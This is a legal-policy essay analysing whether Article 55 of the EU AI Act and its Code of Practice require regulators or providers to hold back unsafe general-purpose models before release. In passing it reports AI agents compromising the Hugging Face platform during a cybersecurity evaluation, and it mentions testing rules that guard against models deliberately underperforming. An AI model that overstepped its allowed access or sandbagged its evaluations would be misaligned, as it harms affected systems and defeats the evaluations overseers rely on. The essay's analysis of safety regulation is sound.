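# Testing Without Prior Approval: Is Article 55 of the EU AI Act Meaningful Safety Regulation?

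## What does Article 55 require, and what would a deployment gate add?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Article 55 applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can write, program and analyse, and other firms build them into their own products. The companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not require them to get a regulator's permission before they release a model.

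That sets Article 55 apart from the older core of the Act, which Kaminski and Selbst describe in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* as product-safety law. The core bans some uses of AI outright and requires a conformity assessment for a "high-risk" tier. This assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. The original draft dates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. When public concern about such systems grew in 2022, legislators added provisions on general-purpose models to a bill whose structure was already set. Those provisions have a different supervisor and different means of enforcement. Kaminski and Selbst write that conformity assessment "just doesn't apply" to these models.

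### Who has to comply

The Act distinguishes a model from the product built around it. A chatbot is an AI system, and the model is one component of it. A model needs at least a user interface to count as a system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

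Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission bases its decision on factors such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it has access to.

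Because capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act adds training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, which calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Kaminski and Selbst report that the research group Epoch AI had found about 20 models above the threshold by May 2025. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes. Crossing it gives a company duties but does not make the model unlawful to release. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as part of the same class.

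Under the Act, a "systemic risk" is one that comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale as other firms build on the model. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including incidents with nuclear material or with chemical and biological agents, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but it doesn't put a number on either.

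The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The European Commission confirms in its guidance that this applies wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones once they offer a model in the EU. A firm that only builds an app on someone else's model is a "downstream provider" and does not take on Article 55 duties by doing so.

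"Placing on the market", the legal term for release, means first making a model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Most arguments about a deployment gate concern what must happen before this point. A provider that builds the model into its own product and offers that product has also placed the model on the market, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. There is an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model within its own EU operations has therefore arguably placed it on the market, even if no customer ever uses it.

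The AI Office is responsible for supervision. The Act defines it as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is not a separate agency, and any mention of the Office in the Act refers to the Commission. A Commission official put the Office's staff at 145 in July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

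### The four duties

Article 55(1) lists four obligations, lettered (a) to (d).

Under point (a), providers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also run and document adversarial tests, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would, e.g. by trying to get it to help with a weapon despite its refusals. The stated purpose is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and point (a) does not state that the model must pass the tests.

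Point (b) is the broadest duty. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. The duty therefore applies both before and after release. The strength of this duty depends on how much mitigation is enough, which point (b) does not specify.

Under point (c), providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but Article 55 sets no deadline in days. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious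 harm to property or the environment. As worded, the definition covers only harms that have already happened, not near misses.

Point (d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The main worry is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the safeguards the provider put around it.

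These four duties add to the lighter ones that Article 53 sets for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright and a public summary of training content. Openly released models are exempt from part of Article 53 unless they carry systemic risk. The Act also keeps what providers hand over under Article 55 confidential, including trade secrets, so the public has no general right to read it.

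Because Article 55's wording is so general, a provider needs a way to show that it has complied. It can follow a European harmonised standard once one exists, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Until there is a standard, it can also rely on the voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead.

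### Two dates and one amendment

The duties have been binding since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In the year between, it could ask providers questions but could not fine them for breaking the rules.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office used the interval to receive information from providers and hold "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate risk. These talks remain its "first tool of choice", but they are now backed by formal powers, which range from requests for information to fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the withdrawal of a model.

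The European Union also amended the Act before the second date. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026 and made many changes to the rules on high-risk systems. It did not change Article 55, so the four duties read as they did in 2024, and it did not change the definitions of provider, systemic risk and placing on the market. The only paragraph it rewrote in the chapter on general-purpose models was Article 56(6), on how the Commission monitors and assesses codes of practice.

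### What makes a rule a gate

A deployment gate is a rule that a developer may not release a model until a named decision-maker finds that the model meets a stated condition. If the decision-maker is a public authority, the gate is a system of prior approval.

A car manufacturer faces a gate because it cannot sell a new type of car in the EU until an approval authority has certified that the type meets set technical requirements. A factory would be under safety regulation without a gate if its owner only had to write a safety plan, follow it and show it to an inspector on request. The owner might take the plan very seriously, and the inspector could punish a bad one, but the machines could run in the meantime.

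Four questions bring out the difference:

1. Who decides whether the product may go ahead?
2. Against what line?
3. At what moment?
4. What happens if the authority says nothing?

Someone other than the state can decide whether a system passes a deployment gate. Kaminski and Selbst explain that under the Act's conformity assessments, the makers of many high-risk systems certify these themselves, while others must go to an outside body. Self-certification is still a gate of sorts, because the maker must formally find that the product meets the requirements before selling it. How much protection this gives probably depends on who checks the finding afterwards.

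The line can be a pass-fail criterion, fixed in advance and the same for everyone, or a standard such as "acceptable risk" that somebody has to interpret case by case. An authority that can veto a release without having to apply a set line has a great deal of discretion. If the line is precise but nobody applies it before release, it serves to assign blame afterward.

The timing of a check matters more for AI than for cars, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in what Soares describes as the first reported case of its kind. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the independent evaluator METR, which investigated the case in August. A gate at release would not control what happens during testing. A check at release can also come too early,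 because the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", according to a recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Recital 114* still calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", through internal or independent external testing as appropriate, and for continuous assessment afterwards. Recitals explain a law's purpose and are not binding by themselves, but EU courts give them real weight when interpreting the law.

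The most revealing of the four tests is what happens when the authority stays silent. If it does nothing, the car stays off the road, but the factory continues production. Some regimes fall in between and let a product through unless the authority objects within a fixed period. Understaffing therefore causes delay where approval is required and a lack of scrutiny where it isn't, and each affects different people.

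The 2026 amendments to the AI Act created a deployment gate for certain high-risk AI systems but did not add one to Article 55. The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing these systems before they go on sale, to verify that they comply with the Act and "may be placed on the market". It covers high-risk systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, where the Act requires outside assessment. In practice this should mean mainly biometric products whose makers have not followed published standards. The provision answers all four questions about a gate: the Commission decides, through a designated testing organisation known as a notified body, against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, before sale, and the product cannot be sold without a finding that it complies. A company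 could therefore need an outside certificate for an emotion-recognition tool but not for the far more capable model it is built on.

Article 55 already requires tests, risk assessments and documentation, which are most of the inputs a deployment gate would need. A gate would add a decision that must be made before release, and someone accountable for making it. The same four questions apply to every regime compared below, including medicine approval, proposed licences for AI developers, and the pre-release reviews that began in the United States in 2026.

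Just before enforcement began, Soares wrote that the first months would help to show whether the Act becomes a meaningful framework for accountability or remains "largely a set of obligations on paper". Critics of a regime without a deployment gate object that it leaves the decision to the provider, which profits from release, so a dangerous model may reach the public before any authority has had to examine it. Defenders reply that much about a model becomes clear only in use, and that continuing duties, backed by fines and withdrawal of the model, protect people better than a single decision before release.

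## Does the law allow the release of a model that tests badly?

Article 55 doesn't specify what happens if a model's evaluation goes badly and the provider wants to release it anyway. The answer depends on how much the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks requires, which can plausibly be read in two ways.

On the procedural reading, a provider complies with Article 55 if it tests competently, analyses what it finds, chooses safeguards for stated reasons and keeps monitoring the model after release. The provider decides how much risk may remain. On the substantive reading, a provider also breaches Article 55 if it leaves in place a serious risk that it could have reduced, however good its paperwork, so some releases are unlawful.

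A provider that found a serious danger and did nothing would breach Article 55 on either reading, because a sound process requires the company to respond to its own results. The readings differ on a provider that does something, but arguably not enough.

Neither reading is settled law. Christoph Winter is general editor of the first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions, published in April 2026. He writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary's contributors are meant to mark where the text is ambiguous, set out the best arguments on each side, and declare any preference of their own.

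### What the words support

Point (b) of Article 55(1) requires a provider to mitigate the risk itself. If legislators had wanted only a system for managing risk, they could have used the phrase "risk management system", as the Act does for high-risk AI systems. Point (b) also names "the placing on the market" as a possible source of risk, so delaying or narrowing the release is a natural way to mitigate it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), on a biological model that could lower the barriers to making bioweapons, describes restricting who can access a model as "a typical mitigation". Withholding the model altogether is the strictest form of that restriction.

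The text also supports the procedural reading. To mitigate a risk is to lessen it, so a company that cuts a risk by a tenth has literally mitigated it. Point (d) requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, which is a standard for the result, though a vague one. Point (b) has no such wording, and a provider's lawyer would argue that the drafters could have required a result there too but chose not to.

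That argument is weaker than it seems, because EU courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a provision without practical effect, and a duty that any token reduction in risk could satisfy would have very little effect. Point (a) also ties adversarial testing to mitigation, so the provider has to act on the findings even if the model doesn't have to pass the tests.

### Purpose and proportionality

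Kaminski and Selbst explain that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets a text in light of its declared purpose. Recital 114, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives some support to both readings. Most of its examples of mitigation are processes, such as risk-management policies and monitoring after release. But the words "for example" show that the list isn't exhaustive, and the list also includes "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". The recital also calls for evaluations before first release, which fits the substantive reading because such evaluations are of little use if the results can't affect whether or how the company releases the model.

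The Act has a dual purpose, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates as ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights" while supporting innovation. For general-purpose models, the European Commission said more simply in 2024 that they should be "safe and trustworthy". That favours the substantive reading, since a dangerous model is not safe even if it is well documented. But in the same passage, the Commission immediately adds that providers need to understand and document their models.

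The drafting history, however, suggests that the Act does not ban unsafe releases. In a 2023 negotiating paper, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, described the general-purpose AI provisions then under negotiation as containing "only very limited obligations" alongside codes of practice. This is weak evidence about the final text, but it makes it harder to argue that all the negotiators thought they were banning such releases.

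Under the general principle of proportionality, EU law must not impose a heavier burden than its aim requires. This rules out an extreme version of the substantive reading, because no company could remove every "possible" systemic risk from a model that millions of people use. A moderate version is still compatible with proportionality. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's ideas about risk with proportionality and with the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP comes from British workplace-safety law, under which an employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost or effort of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Applied to Article 55, the test would require a provider to adopt a cheap filter that blocks most misuse, but not to spend a year on one that blocks slightly more.

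On balance, the moderate substantive reading fits the text and purpose better, because it gives "mitigate" some force without requiring a risk-free model. It is weaker on legal certainty, since a company that faces heavy fines should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. The AI Office could much more easily defend a finding against a provider that skipped an obvious safeguard than against one that made a debatable choice.

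Even on the procedural reading, Article 55 imposes a duty to evaluate models, which is rare elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed jurisdictions with no frontier model developer, counting the EU as one of them. In the others, they found no binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model.

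### The missing level of acceptable risk

Neither reading sets an acceptable level of risk. Under the procedural reading, someone still has to decide how thorough the process must be, and under the substantive reading, someone has to decide which risks are serious and how much effort a given reduction in risk is worth.

The gap is most awkward for a model whose dangers no safeguard can reduce. If withholding a model doesn't count as mitigation, the provider has no risk left that it could reduce and may release the model, so the duty is weakest where the danger is hardest to fix. If withholding does count, a provider can reduce any risk by keeping its model off the market, and the Act has no threshold for acceptable risk that would stop the duty from banning every model.

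Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, sees this openness as a defect in the concept of systemic risk. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act was supposed to deal with uncertainty about AI but has made it a permanent part of the law. The Act classifies models using a capability test and a compute threshold, both based on existing models. In Carey's view, these benchmarks don't specify which harms the law is meant to prevent, provide "no substantive criteria" for identifying a model's specific risks, and don't indicate how to mitigate those risks. The Act leaves that work to the Code of Practice, future standards and the providers themselves, a delegation that critics of self-assessment object to in itself.

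Carey uses EU fishing rules to show the trouble with writing unsettled science into law. Legislators regulated the mesh of nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the theory, because taking the large fish removed the ones most likely to breed large offspring. A fixed danger threshold for AI could go wrong in the same way. But Carey thinks vague duties are a problem too, because a company that meets them may gain a reputation for safety that it hasn't earned.

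Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, warn that the concept of systemic risk is too vague to guide practice if people simply recognise it when they see it, and they report that critics have called systemic-risk duties "risk theatre". They also object that the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, although less advanced ones can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. A provider could therefore argue that a danger common to many ordinary models is not "systemic" and so falls outside Article 55's duty to mitigate.

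Carey's criticism is strongest as a point about predictability, but it does not show that the duty is empty. Courts routinely apply open standards such as "reasonable care", which become more definite as cases accumulate. Article 55 has hardly begun that process, and the first providers to face enforcement will bear most of the uncertainty. Carey does not conclude that general-purpose AI should go unregulated.

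### The stricter wording for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the Act does set a condition for release, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design. The risk that remains after all the safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

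The German electrical engineering association VDE tells manufacturers that a system may not go on the market if its overall residual risk is not acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the requirements for lawful sale as aimed at reducing risk to an acceptable level. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. A high-risk system that tests badly against its thresholds therefore can't lawfully go on sale until its provider fixes the problem.

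In most cases the provider carries out this check itself, which makes it less demanding than it sounds. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, the procedure is "internal control", with no outside body involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which reproduces the wording from before the 2026 amendments. Only biometrics can require an outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the steps: the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and verifies its own design process. Article 9 doesn't set a number for acceptable risk, and the provider usually chooses the metrics and thresholds. The article also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate or eliminate.

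Even so, a provider's legal position changes if it must itself judge the risk acceptable before selling a system. If its files show that it judged the risk unacceptable and sold the system anyway, it has clearly broken the law. Under Article 55, the same files would lead to a dispute over what "mitigate" means.

The contrast is very good evidence that a provider of a general-purpose model needs no certificate, from itself or anyone else, before release, but weaker evidence that Article 55 sets no standard for the result. Conformity assessment is a way of proving that a product meets a standard, and a law can impose the standard without requiring that proof in advance. The general-purpose rules were also added late, so differences in wording may reflect haste as much as choice.

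The difference also has a practical reason. Under Article 9, risk measurements and test thresholds depend on a system's intended purpose. A hiring tool has one, so its maker can define an unacceptable error rate. A model that writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions has no single purpose on which to base a threshold. Legislators could not simply have copied Article 9, but they could have set limits for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

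EU legislators have since shown that a release condition can work without a certificate or a numerical threshold. The 2026 amendments prohibit providers from putting an AI system on the market without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if it foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to a recital of the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. No authority has to approve the system first. Image generators thus face an explicit rule of the kind that the substantive reading has to infer from Article 55. Lawyers opposing that reading could argue that legislators know how to write such a rule and left Article 55 alone, while lawyers defending it could reply that legislators evidently regard this kind of duty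 as workable and proportionate.

The stricter rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, partly because technical standards were late. Article 55 is worded more loosely but is already in force.

### What a code or a standard does for a provider

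The duty itself contains so little that much depends on how a provider can show it has complied. The three routes in Article 55(2) differ in legal weight.

A provider that relies on an approved code of practice knows, in practice, what evidence the AI Office will expect, and does not have to invent its own method. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55, and departing from the code does not by itself break the law. Under the current Code of Practice, signatories judge risks against acceptance criteria that they write themselves, so following it does not hold them to an official limit.

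Complying with a European harmonised standard gives a provider more protection. In the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, it grants a "presumption of conformity", but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". The authority must then assume that the provider has met the duty unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. A standard that covered only testing methods would create no presumption that the provider had met its mitigation duties.

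Article 55(2) gives no reason why only standards earn the presumption, but it may be that they go through a more formal process. The Commission formally requests a harmonised standard from one of three recognised European standards organisations, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as private bodies governed by EU law. The Commission can then check the result against its request before the standard takes legal effect. The process for a code of practice is less formal, and signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved the 2025 Code as adequate, but Article 55(2) attaches no presumption to that approval.

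The third route, "alternative adequate means of compliance", keeps the code voluntary, but the company has to show that its own method is adequate. This raises the original problem again, because whether a method is adequate depends on what it has to achieve. On the procedural reading, the company could submit a competent risk process of its own. On the substantive reading, it would also have to show that no serious risk remains that it could reasonably have reduced.

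A future standard could largely settle whether companies may release a model that tests badly. If it set maximum rates of harmful responses for particular dangers, companies would in practice treat those rates as the limits for release. A standard that only described how to run a risk assessment would instead strengthen the procedural reading, because companies that followed it would be legally presumed to comply.

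### One model under both readings

In an invented case, a company tests a new model and finds that, with safeguards off, it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. With safeguards on, it refuses nearly all plain requests to do this, but skilled testers who disguise their requests still succeed in 20 of 100 attempts. The company's engineers expect to have a better filter within six weeks, which would cut that to 5 in 100. Until then, the company could offer the model only to vetted security firms. It decides instead to release the model to everyone immediately and records its reasons: defenders need the model too, competitors are close behind, and it will monitor accounts for abuse.

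This release is probably lawful on the procedural reading. The company used demanding tests, understood the results, weighed alternatives and put some safeguards in place. The AI Office could challenge the quality of the work, for instance if the testers had never tried disguised requests or if the monitoring was planned but never carried out. It could not object merely because it would have waited the six weeks.

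On the substantive reading, the company would struggle to show that it complied. It knew of a measure that would remove three-quarters of the successful attacks and delay the release by only six weeks, and it could have served defenders in the meantime. The company's best reply is that the delay would be disproportionate. Six weeks may be a long time if criminals already have similar tools and hospitals or power companies are waiting for the model to help them find weaknesses in their own systems. The AI Office would have to weigh that claim against the extra attacks it expected without the measure, and the evidence on both sides would be poor.

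Now suppose the company waits and installs the better filter. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in three tries with the old filter, or in about fourteen with the new one. The new filter is a real improvement, but it won't stop a patient criminal unless the company also detects and blocks repeated attempts. The procedural reading allows this release too. The substantive reading allows it only if no further measure is reasonably available, but the company could still reasonably restrict access to vetted firms.

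The law sets no pass-fail criterion for lifting that restriction, such as disguised requests succeeding less than once in a thousand attempts. The company must therefore decide for itself when the remaining risk is low enough for general release. If the AI Office disagrees, it can use its enforcement powers, including withdrawal of the model, but by then the model may already have been on the market for some time.

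## Does the Code of Practice make providers hold back unsafe models?

Unlike Article 55, the Code of Practice sets a condition for releasing a model. A provider that signs its Safety and Security chapter promises to release a model only if the systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable", and otherwise to make the model safer, restrict it or keep it off the market. But the provider writes the acceptance criteria and decides whether the model meets them. The Code therefore requires a provider to hold back a model that fails the provider's own criteria, but does much less to prevent those criteria from being too lenient.

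The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55; the other two cover transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake led the independent experts, appointed by the Commission, who wrote the Safety and Security chapter in nine months. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full, with a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs.

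Companies carry out most of the chapter's duties through two documents. The Safety and Security Framework is a company-wide rulebook that describes how the company assesses systemic risks and which risks it will count as acceptable. The Model Report applies that rulebook to one model and gives the company's reasons for releasing it.

### Four steps before release

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment cycle, which Measure 1.2 divides into four steps, before it places a model on the EU market. It must repeat the cycle if later events, such as a marked change in the model's capabilities or a near miss, undermine the result. Near misses count even though the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them.

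A company that signs the Code starts by identifying risks. It must examine four, whatever it built its model for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios showing how each harm could happen.

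It then analyses each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, working out how the model could lead to harm, and estimating how probable and severe that harm is. The rules on testing are demanding. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities with at least the skill of a real attacker, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. The final estimate can be much looser, since a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

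In the third step, the company compares its findings with the criteria in its Framework and adds a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities the model may gain after the assessment, tests that missed something, and safeguards that users may get round. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify a size.

Measure 4.2 governs the last step, the decision whether to go ahead. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if the risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, then before going any further it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

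The Code of Practice is stricter about withholding unsafe models than the wording of Article 55. It also covers a case the Act leaves open, a danger that no safeguard can reduce. A signatory that judges such a danger unacceptable must withhold the model, whether or not that counts as "mitigation" under the Act.

### Criteria that the provider writes

Measure 4.2 depends on the word "acceptable", and Measure 4.1 lets the provider decide most of what that word means. For each of the four listed risks, the provider must set risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. For example, a cyber tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The tiers must be measurable, though today's tests may not measure them reliably, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the provider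 may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Framework must include a tier that the company's models have not reached, so if a model has passed every tier, the company has to define a higher one. Measure 1.1 also requires the company to describe in advance the safeguards it would need at each tier, and to estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.

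However, reaching a tier may only mean that the company needs stronger safeguards, and it can release the model once it judges them good enough. A Framework could contain five tiers without naming any capability that would make the company refuse to release a model.

The provider must also explain how using its criteria "ensures" that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is somewhat circular, because the Code never defines acceptable risk. The main constraint is that the tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

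CSET (2025), a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance is an important protection because it prevents providers from changing them when a release is at stake. This is right as long as a company leaves its Framework alone, but Measure 1.3 lets signatories revise their Frameworks. A company must have approved its Framework at least two weeks before release, and the Code doesn't make clear whether that deadline also covers later revisions. A company that changes its criteria must record what it changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version. These duties make a convenient last-minute change visible and embarrassing, but the Code doesn't clearly forbid it.

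In aviation, regulators rather than manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable. Henry Papadatos's commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight hours. That is about one accident in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Papadatos wants future rules to work towards similar explicit limits for AI, but concedes that they are hard to define for every risk while the field's methods are so new.

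### What the AI Office receives, and when

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

A company might write, for example, that its judgment holds only while its filter for questions about pathogens withstands skilled attackers. If someone publishes a way around the filter, the company must reassess the model and update the report. The report must also include relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can therefore see some of the model's actual outputs and ask for more.

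The deadlines give the AI Office little time to read a company's documents before release. Suppose a company plans to put its first covered model on the market on Monday 1 March 2027. It must approve its Framework, a general rulebook, by 15 February and give the AI Office access within five business days, by 22 February. (The approval deadline can be earlier, because the company must also approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk.) The Model Report is due by the time of release. The AI Office might therefore have the Framework for only a week before release, and receive the Model Report only when the model is released.

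Measure 7.7 permits a further delay of up to 15 business days, to 22 March in this example, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company hands over an interim report without delay. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include the test results, the description of the safeguards or the reports of external evaluators. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it, while the public is already using the model.

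The AI Office has no decision to make about the release at any of these deadlines. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply, and no measure in the chapter provides for one. The finding of good faith concerns only late paperwork, not the model itself. If the AI Office refused to make that finding, the company would have to file the full report on time, which in practice could delay the release if the report was unfinished.

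Under the rules on similar models in Appendix 2, a company may treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" if, among other conditions, the company has judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office "has received its Model Report". The AI Office does not have to approve the report or even read it. Models released before the chapter's publication can also serve as reference models without having gone through the cycle. In either case, the company must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Later models that the company considers no more dangerous than the reference model then face lighter duties and are exempt from external testing.

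### When an outsider has to test the model

Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent external evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test a model for systemic risks. The external evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models, and they must not depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence.

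There are two exceptions. Under the first, the company needs no external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exception is sensible for small updates, and a model that clearly surpasses its predecessors should not qualify for it.

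The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It may then go ahead without one, but must explain why in the Model Report and treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This seems the weaker of the two exceptions, because qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for the newest dangers.

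An external evaluator has no veto either. Measure 7.2 requires the company to report whether and how the evaluator's findings informed its decision, so the company can release a model over the evaluator's objections if it justifies doing so. The objections may still become public. After release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with minimal safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the access rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

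### Two companies with equally dangerous models

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each test a new model with volunteers who have no laboratory training. The volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Without AI, 5 in 100 succeed, compared with 15 in 100 when they use either model with its safeguards off.

Alder's Framework sets a critical tier at 10 in 100. Once a model reaches that tier, Alder offers it only to vetted laboratories until outside testers can no longer get round its safeguards. Alder's model has reached this tier but not the next one, at 50 in 100. Testers can still get round the model's safeguards, so Alder is holding back the general release.

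Birch sets its critical tier at 25 in 100 and applies a safety margin that lowers the threshold to 20. Its model is below 20, so Birch judges the risk acceptable and releases the model to everyone with ordinary safeguards.

Both companies have measurable tiers, including at least one that has not been reached, a safety margin and a written justification. Alder does nothing wrong by being cautious, but it would break its promise under Measure 4.2 if it released the model generally while its own determination was negative. The AI Office could show this from Alder's files without arguing about biology.

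A case against Birch would be harder to make. The AI Office would probably have to argue that a tier at 25 in 100 isn't "appropriate". Alder's stricter tier would help that argument, because the glossary ties best practice to what providers of such models accept as working best. But if five other developers also set the tier at 25, Alder would look like the outlier. The AI Office could instead argue that Birch's safety margin is too small, since real attackers may be more skilled and more patient than volunteers. The chapter's recitals support both sides, since they endorse the precautionary principle and an interpretation focused on reducing systemic risk, but also call for measures proportionate to the risk.

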